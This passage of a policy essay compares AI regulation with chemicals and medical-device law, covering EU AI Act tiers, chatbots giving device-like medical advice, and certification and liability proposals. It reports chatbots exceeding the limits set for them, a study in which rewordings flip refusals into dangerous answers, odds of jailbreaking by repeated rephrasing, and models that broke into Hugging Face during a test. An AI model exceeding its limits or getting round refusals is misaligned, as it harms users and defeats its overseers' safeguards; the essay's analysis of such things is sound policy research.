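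Its examples of unclear cases are more convincing than its headline figure. Software that analyses batteries might be a safety component in one product and an ordinary maintenance tool in another. A tool that analyses documents may be high-risk in a personnel department and low-risk in marketing. The institute therefore warned that the assumption of one intended purpose for each use case "might not always hold".

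### Two tools and five experts

*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test, in which five AI ethics experts classified the same two open-source systems under the Act as amended in 2026. All five put a tool that ranks CVs in the high-risk tier. The other tool outlines body parts in medical scans and predicts statistics about the patient's body. Three experts called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell.

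The researchers had chosen the scan tool because its tier was open to dispute. Their software uses a language model to extract facts from a system's documentation and a fixed script to choose the tier. It had classed the scan tool as a system that sorts people by their biometric data. Most of the experts accepted every fact the model had extracted, but they disagreed about the tier. Two thought the documentation did not support applying the biometric rule. The experts had seen the software's output before answering, which may have biased them towards its classification, and none of them was a lawyer.

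The CV tool has one function, which the Act lists, while the scan tool's tier depended on a secondary function that most of its users might never need. This difference matters for general-purpose products.

### Language models as classifiers

If people find the tiers difficult, firms may ask a language model to classify their systems instead. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) had one model write 339 descriptions of AI systems, each designed to fit a particular tier. A second, smaller model then classified them using a search tool that retrieved relevant articles of the Act.

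| Tier | Descriptions | Share the model found | Share of its labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% |
| Limited | 84 | 88% | 51% |
| Minimal | 99 | 29% | 97% |

The model put most of the minimal-risk systems in a higher tier, usually the limited one. This over-classification would cost firms fairly little, because the limited tier mainly requires them to tell people they are dealing with AI. The model also missed about one high-risk system in eight, which is a more serious error.

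The study tested agreement between two models as much as legal accuracy, because the "right" tier was the one the first model had been told to write for, and no lawyer checked it. Some descriptions fitted two tiers. For example, a system that manipulates social media to influence voters was labelled high-risk but could count as prohibited. Stronger models than the second one were available by 2026.

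*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight AI assistants on 110 questions about the Act, most written by experts. Depending on the assistant, about 62% to 90% of answers met every marking criterion. Only two of the five specialist assistants outscored all three general-purpose ones overall.

The assistants most often failed a question about an exception to the high-risk tier, namely whether a system that only structures or deduplicates information for a listed use is high-risk. The marking scheme required a clear "no", and the assistants lost the mark in 45 of 48 gradings, typically for answering "not necessarily". Their answer was arguably better than the official one, because the exceptions do not cover systems that profile people. The researchers accepted that the result may partly reflect the question writer's preference.

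Another common failure involved a company that wanted to use a high-risk system for a new purpose that was not high-risk. In 39 of 48 gradings, the answer did not make clear that the company would no longer need to keep logs. The best-scoring assistant told the company to keep them for at least six months, as if the tier depended on the software rather than its use.

### Chatbots that behave like medical devices

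In all these tests, someone uses a description of a system to find its tier, but a description of a general chatbot may be wrong.

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether they could induce two popular language models to give the sort of output that FDA regulates as a device. FDA had not authorised any language model for clinical decision support. The models readily gave such output across a range of clinical scenarios. The study's 2024 preprint reported that they did so even when instructed to stay within FDA's guidance.

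The models left their permitted role most often in simulated emergencies, according to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, an article from the health policy institute where Weissman is a fellow. FDA has the strongest reason to limit the models' role in emergencies, and it is stricter about urgent advice, because a doctor has little time to check it.

The study measured the kind of advice and not its quality, so correct advice that saved a life would count as device-like output. The researchers also set out to elicit this output, so their results do not show how often it occurs in ordinary conversations. Developers have released several generations of models since 2024, and newer ones may follow the study's instructions better. But the difficulty applies generally to models that write free text, because their developers cannot list every possible answer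 in advance as the maker of a dosing calculator can.

In Weissman's test, the product itself went outside the limits it had been given, in response to a question. The medical device record contains nothing quite like this. When doctors put bile duct stents into leg arteries, the stents did not change, and the doctors chose to depart from the label. A user who asks a chatbot about chest pain may not know that it has been given any limits.

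A regulator therefore cannot assume that a chatbot's stated use describes what it does, let alone what people do with it. But because the chatbot itself can depart from its stated use, regulators can test for this before its release. They can ask it thousands of medical questions and count how often it stays within that use, whereas testing a stent could not have shown that surgeons would put it in the wrong vessel.

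### Doctors and patients who ask anyway

Getting medical advice from a general chatbot takes no special skill. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 interview study, German doctors training in general practice described using language models to suggest diagnoses they might have missed. Several said they formed their own view before asking the model for a second opinion. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded". Interviews can show how doctors use the models but not how many use them, and the doctors may have described their most careful habits.

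Patients usually cannot check the advice in the same way. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, notes that general-purpose models carry disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions, while the public increasingly uses them for health decisions.

ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots in healthcare first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. It named ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, and said that they can give answers that are "sometimes dangerous". ECRI compiles the list with input from engineers, scientists and clinicians, so the ranking is an expert warning rather than a count of injuries.

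### Whether a chatbot already needs approval

Some lawyers and researchers think existing law already covers such products. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health, the health version of OpenAI's chatbot, is an unregulated medical device and that FDA should have to intervene. They say its intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them for care, and that it lacks real safeguards against large-scale use for other purposes.

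American law gives this argument some support. FDA looks beyond the label to determine a product's intended use, so a disclaimer alone does not settle what that use is. FDA has normally neither authorised nor exempted a general chatbot, so its maker falls outside the protection for firms that merely know about a new use. The exemption for decision-support software does not cover software for patients. The argument is stronger for a product designed and sold for health questions than for a general assistant that also answers them.

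The maker of a general chatbot can reply that it claims no medical purpose for the product. This reply is stronger under EU law than under American law, because in the EU the maker's intention decides whether a product is a medical device, as it did for the BioSemi brain recorder. *Doctor Chatbot* (Hauglid and Mahler, 2023) notes that EU guidance also requires the medical purpose to concern individual patients.

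The same test counts against firms that do make medical claims. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies*, a 2024 article, describes chatbots that claim to give patients medical advice as "likely illegal" on the EU market. Two firms could therefore sell the same language model, one lawfully as a general assistant and the other unlawfully as a virtual doctor, even if both products gave a patient the same answer.

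Weissman's results weaken the reply as a safety argument, because a patient can learn little about what a chatbot will say from a statement that it is not for medical use. The reply may still work as a legal argument, at least in the EU, where the maker's intention decides whether a product is a medical device. A stricter test based on what a product can do would also have a drawback, because nearly every general chatbot can discuss symptoms and would therefore become a medical device.

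Approval would also be hard to design. According to the 2026 review, EU and UK device rules require makers to demonstrate safety and performance, and to assess and validate each update in a structured way. The FDA lets makers of AI devices agree some updates with it in advance, within set bounds. Those requirements suit software that looks for one disease. The maker of a general model would have to say which of the many possible medical questions its evidence covered, and repeat much of the work whenever it replaced the model. Some users would also lose advice they could not easily get elsewhere. Penn LDI's article suggests that chatbots could help people without clinical training during emergencies.

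Hauglid and Mahler worry about products that escape both sets of EU rules. Their main example is a therapy chatbot, which could respond badly to signs of suicide risk. The AI Act's tier for medical software follows the device class, so such a chatbot can avoid the high-risk requirements if it is in a low class or is not legally a device. Hauglid and Mahler wrote about the draft Act, but the final version kept this link. The Commission's draft guidelines would not close the gap for ordinary medical advice. Their presumption about broadly presented systems concerns the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage but not everyday questions about symptoms.

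### What regulators have done

The FDA has concentrated on products that their makers present as medical. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*. Neither that meeting nor the FDA's wider consultation on generative AI devices in August 2026 decides when a general chatbot counts as a medical device.

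The EU has not settled that question either, and the proposed revision of its device regulation could loosen the rules for some software. In both the UK and the EU, the duties to prove safety and control updates begin only once a product counts as a medical device.

FDA's request for comments on how to evaluate the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices, open until 1 December 2025, is the closest it has come to addressing the problem that Weissman and colleagues found. Monitoring after sale could reveal that a product gives advice outside its stated use. But FDA asked about devices, and a general chatbot whose maker disclaims any medical purpose may never be monitored as one.

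## Whether chemicals and devices are a fair guide to AI

Unlike a stent, a chatbot can go beyond its stated use when it answers a question, which is one reason to doubt that the record in chemicals and devices applies to AI. Many people assume that it does. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for an approval system like the FDA's in October 2026. A few researchers have made the comparison in detail, and they would copy different parts of the older regimes.

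### The published comparisons

The fullest comparison with devices is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts. The institute, a British research body, concludes that foundation models are at least as complex as class III devices, more novel, and possibly as dangerous. It recommends that a regulator approve the models before sale and separately approve high-risk products built on them. It credits the FDA's success to five features working together: scrutiny that rises with risk and novelty, early contact with developers, wide access to company data, a burden of proof on the developer, and a balance between safety and access.

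Those features describe FDA's strictest route. By the institute's count, only about 2% of medical software is in class III, so the record of the 510(k) route is at least as relevant. The institute also has doubts, because approval is expensive, which favours large firms, and FDA relies so heavily on industry experts that it regularly waives its conflict-of-interest rule for advisers. FDA also judges devices in narrow contexts. People broadly agree on how a device can cause harm, and the danger starts when the product reaches customers, where FDA can step in. By contrast, if someone uses an AI model to write phishing emails, the risk could have arisen in training, at release or in a product that another company built.

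*Certified Safe* (2024) bases its proposal for regulating AI on aircraft certification. A developer would need a regulator's permission to train a model using more than about 10^26 operations. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The proposal depends on few applicants, clear stages of development, and a regulator that can take a product out of use, as the US aviation authority did when it grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX in 2024.

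*Certified Safe* mainly doubts the list of requirements and the training-compute threshold. Nobody yet knows which requirements would make a model safe to release. And as methods improve and chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more firms while missing more dangerous models. The paper repeats a forecast that a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, at a cost of over $150 million, would cost $1 million to train by 2028. The regulator would want to raise the threshold to limit its workload, but also to lower it so that dangerous models stay covered.

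*Certified Safe* also reports arguments from *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a long study of FDA's power. Ezell and Carpenter expect approval to make firms test more, because a regulator sets a higher bar for launch than the firm would. They doubt that anyone could write a complete list of requirements for risks as new as AI's, and they warn that the number of firms could be "so large as to defy manageability".

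Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, look further down the supply chain, at firms and individuals who modify someone else's model. They would first require the original developer to guard against dangerous modifications. Their appendix collects precedents from other industries:

| Older rule | What it requires | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
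| Generic drugs | The maker shows that its drug is equivalent to the original | The modifier shows that the model still meets safety benchmarks |
| Changes to approved drugs (EU, UK) | Notice of minor changes, prior approval of major ones | New approval after a major modification |
| Aircraft modifications | A supplemental certificate covering the effect on the whole aircraft | Tests of the modified model as a whole |
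| Explosives ingredients (EU) | Sellers check buyers' reasons and report suspicious orders | Checks on people who want to modify a model heavily |
| Food additives (US) | Directions that keep users within safe limits | Stated limits for safe operation |
| Food supply (EU) | Each business records its suppliers and customers | Records of the original model and the changes |

Williams and colleagues would add duties for modifiers later, if modified models cause enough harm. These would cover people who knowingly and significantly weaken a regulated model's safeguards, or who have other grounds to think they have created an unacceptable risk. The researchers concede that this leaves much to the modifier's judgement. They also found verified cases of harm "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because harm is hard to trace to a modification. That is a weakness in a plan that waits for harm, since the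 FDA waited years for reports about morcellators.

Other proposals draw on fields besides chemicals and devices. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) expected industry and government to converge on something like FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have the US government set hazard levels like those for nuclear sites and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The nuclear and laboratory levels apply to a few supervised places, so they fit a developer's own computers better than a chatbot with millions of users.

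### What the provider can see

The chemicals record is too pessimistic in one respect about AI models that a company keeps on its own servers. The company can see from its logs what people ask, and it can act within hours by refusing requests or closing accounts. It therefore depends much less on customers' reports than a REACH supplier, which cannot see how its solvent is used after it leaves the factory.

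A provider's logs don't always show how its model is being used. A request to rank 20 CVs looks the same whether it comes from a recruiter or from a student testing the software. If people use the model through another firm's product, the provider may see only that firm's requests.

Once a developer publishes the weights, it gives up this control, and the model becomes harder to contain than a chemical because people can copy the weights endlessly, whereas a solvent gets used up. A firm with the weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of its own changes than one that fine-tunes through the provider's servers, as Williams and colleagues note, but this helps only if the firm is careful.

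### Cheap changes

Changing an AI model takes far less than turning one chemical into another, which usually requires a plant and, beyond small quantities, a new REACH registration. Williams and colleagues cite 2023 research which found that most of the techniques it studied for improving finished models raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

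Those figures are old, but they show the scale of the problem. A fivefold gain would give a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations the scores of one trained with 1.5 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold. If the modification took 1% of the original compute, the modifier would use 3 × 10^23 operations, far below the EU's one-third threshold.

Someone who modifies a model can also make it less safe by accident. In another study, researchers fine-tuned models on ordinary, harmless data and found that the models became less safe. A coating firm that moves its work indoors knows that it has changed the conditions of use, but a company that fine-tunes a model may not realize that it has made the model less safe.

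This difference counts against classifying a model only once, at the original developer. Aviation's test for modifications is better than one based on a share of compute, because a supplemental certificate depends on how a new part affects the whole aircraft, however small the part is. But a similar test would be hard to apply to AI because so many people modify models. Williams and colleagues report that the Hugging Face platform hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. If 1% needed a review, that would be 9,000 reviews, about three times the number of 510(k) clearances FDA issues in a year.

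### Abilities that appear late

Surgeons used morcellators for 23 years before FDA's first warning, so late discovery of a hazard is not new. But the hazard itself was the same in 2014 as in 1991. An AI model's hazard can grow after release, because users can give the model new abilities by connecting it to a search engine or to a program that lets it work through many steps. A tier set on release day can therefore become wrong even if the tests were right.

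Tests before release also prove less for AI models than for cars. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, note that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand a slower one, because engineers understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory for language models. The researchers took 160 dangerous requests, reworded the instructions around each in 20 ways, and collected 35,200 answers from 11 models. Even a change in capitalization could turn a refusal into a dangerous answer. For most models the safety score varied by at least 5% across the wordings, and for one it varied by 20%. The scores depend on another model's marking of the answers. The models tested were also fairly small, with up to 70 billion parameters, so the leading systems may do better.

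That experiment measured refusals, which are a safeguard. Tests of ability are more reliable when they find a danger than when they don't. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, which is sound evidence for a higher tier. A model that fails may only have needed a better prompt, so its failure is weaker evidence for a lower tier.

AI regulators have an advantage over FDA. Most experiments on models take much less time than a flight test or a clinical trial, as *Certified Safe* notes, so a regulator could repeat them whenever users find a new technique.

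### The few who mean harm

REACH and device law mostly deal with people who do not want to hurt anyone. A painter wants to stay healthy and a surgeon wants the patient to recover, so advice on safe use can work. Such advice will not stop someone who wants help with a cyberattack. Sorting models by intended use does not help either, because providers do not advertise their models for cyberattacks and attackers will not take on a provider's duties under Article 25 of the EU AI Act.

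If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, a single dangerous request will almost certainly fail, but someone who tries 100 different wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99^100), assuming each attempt is independent. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can detect repeated refusals and close the account after the fifth. When people run released weights themselves, nobody tracks the refusals.

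The closest chemicals law is the EU's rule on explosives ingredients, and REACH inspections don't show how well that rule works. Of the five differences, this one most limits what we can learn from the older record. It matters most for frontier models, where one successful misuse could do enormous damage.

### Models that last months

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts the 10 to 15 years that a drug takes from discovery to registration with AI models that often last only 10 to 15 months. The comparison is unfair to the FDA, because much of a drug's time is spent on research and trials. The agency's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, according to *Certified Safe*. Even so, an 11-month review would take up most of such a model's commercial life.

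Correcting a tier takes longer still. FDA moved prolapse mesh to class III more than seven years after first warning about it. An AI company that replaces its model every year would release seven successors in that time. A wrong tier therefore does less lasting damage for a single model than for a device, provided the company withdraws the old model and has not published its weights. But a tier that names particular models will always be out of date. The mesh order avoided this by covering a type of product, including versions that nobody had yet made.

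AI models are replaced quickly, but the device record counts against using a lighter review that compares each model with the one before, as 510(k) does. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes "predicate creep", in which generations of devices drift away from the use that FDA first reviewed. Developers want each new model to be more capable than the last, so small changes could add up faster than they do for devices.

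### The case for regulating uses alone

The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, gathered experts who thought the FDA's approach best suited finished applications, because their safety and effectiveness can be tested. They thought regulating the underlying model this way might be intractable, since a regulator would have to identify every possible harm in advance. They still wanted developers to document their models so that others could evaluate the applications.

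Commentators who are wary of new regulation often reach the same conclusion. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) prefers to apply existing laws to AI within each sector. This keeps harmless uses out of the higher tier and leaves the decision to regulators who know hospitals or banks.

Stanovsky and colleagues propose sorting applications into two tiers. High-risk applications would need a person involved in decisions and audits of real outputs, while the rest would need warnings, modelled partly on an American law on labelling hazardous household products. But Kretschmer and colleagues doubt that human oversight works at the scale of AI use. People cannot check every output, and a sample will usually miss rare failures. If one output in 10,000 is dangerous and a reviewer checks 1,000 at random, the chance of finding no dangerous ones is about 90%.

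Rules on uses can handle hiring, credit and medical advice, but *Certified Safe* makes the best argument against relying on them alone, which is that a model can be dangerous before it has any application. Thieves could steal a newly trained model, or its developer could use it internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved. Regulators of applications also have too little access to the model to judge its safety. Even Lorica considers it practical, at least in principle, to require companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop the next one, though it is unclear who would set the criteria.

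### The case for regulating models

A check on one model reaches every product built on it, and only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Requiring approval also gives companies a reason to produce evidence. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency made companies find out. Fines are a weaker incentive because rich technology firms can budget for them. REACH's "no data, no market" rule partly supports her point. It produced the data, but the quality was uneven.

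If approval has to cover everything a model might do, the AI Now experts' objection about unknown harms is hard to answer, and regulators would repeat the mistake that FDA avoided when it left hernia mesh in class II. It would be better to approve models only against a short list of severe dangers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* limits its hazard levels to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A regulator can write tests for those dangers, although the tests will miss some abilities, and can leave hiring software to the rules on how AI is used.

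Staffing is a more practical obstacle. The Ada Lovelace Institute puts the FDA's workforce at about 18,000 and its budget at about $8 billion, though both cover food, drugs and tobacco as well as devices. An approval body as small as the evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office would have to rely on companies' own tests, much as ECHA relies on suppliers' safety reports.

### Letting liability do more

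Kretschmer and colleagues would rely more on liability than on tiers. They note that since the 1990s lawmakers have mostly held digital companies liable after a breach of the law instead of requiring them to anticipate harm. They think the prospect of liability would push AI firms to know what data went into a system and how to retrain it after a breach. Who pays would depend partly on what caused the harm. Hiring software, for example, may go wrong because jobs have changed since its training, or because applicants have learned to game it.

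Under liability law, nobody has to choose a tier for a general-purpose product, because a court considers one harm from one use. With morcellators, lawyers' attention may have helped to change surgeons' practice, but it came only after two decades of use. The EU was considering two liability laws when Kretschmer and colleagues wrote. Lawmakers have since adopted the one that extends product liability to software, and the Commission has withdrawn the one specific to AI.

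*Certified Safe* objects that an injured person would struggle to prove negligence because even developers understand their models poorly. Firms that follow industry practice would also rarely be liable, so they would have little reason to invent better safeguards. And some harms could exceed everything a company owns. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected payout is at most $10 million, so liability gives it about a hundredth of the incentive it should have.

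Lawmakers could answer the first two objections by making developers liable without proof of negligence. Compulsory insurance would only partly address the third. The Ada Lovelace Institute points to nuclear waste and financial crises as cases where private insurance could not cover the risk and governments had to. Liability works for harms that a court can trace and a company can afford to compensate, such as a biased rejection that an applicant can document. For the severe risks of frontier models, *Certified Safe* recommends liability as a supplement to the approval process, to give developers another reason to comply with it.
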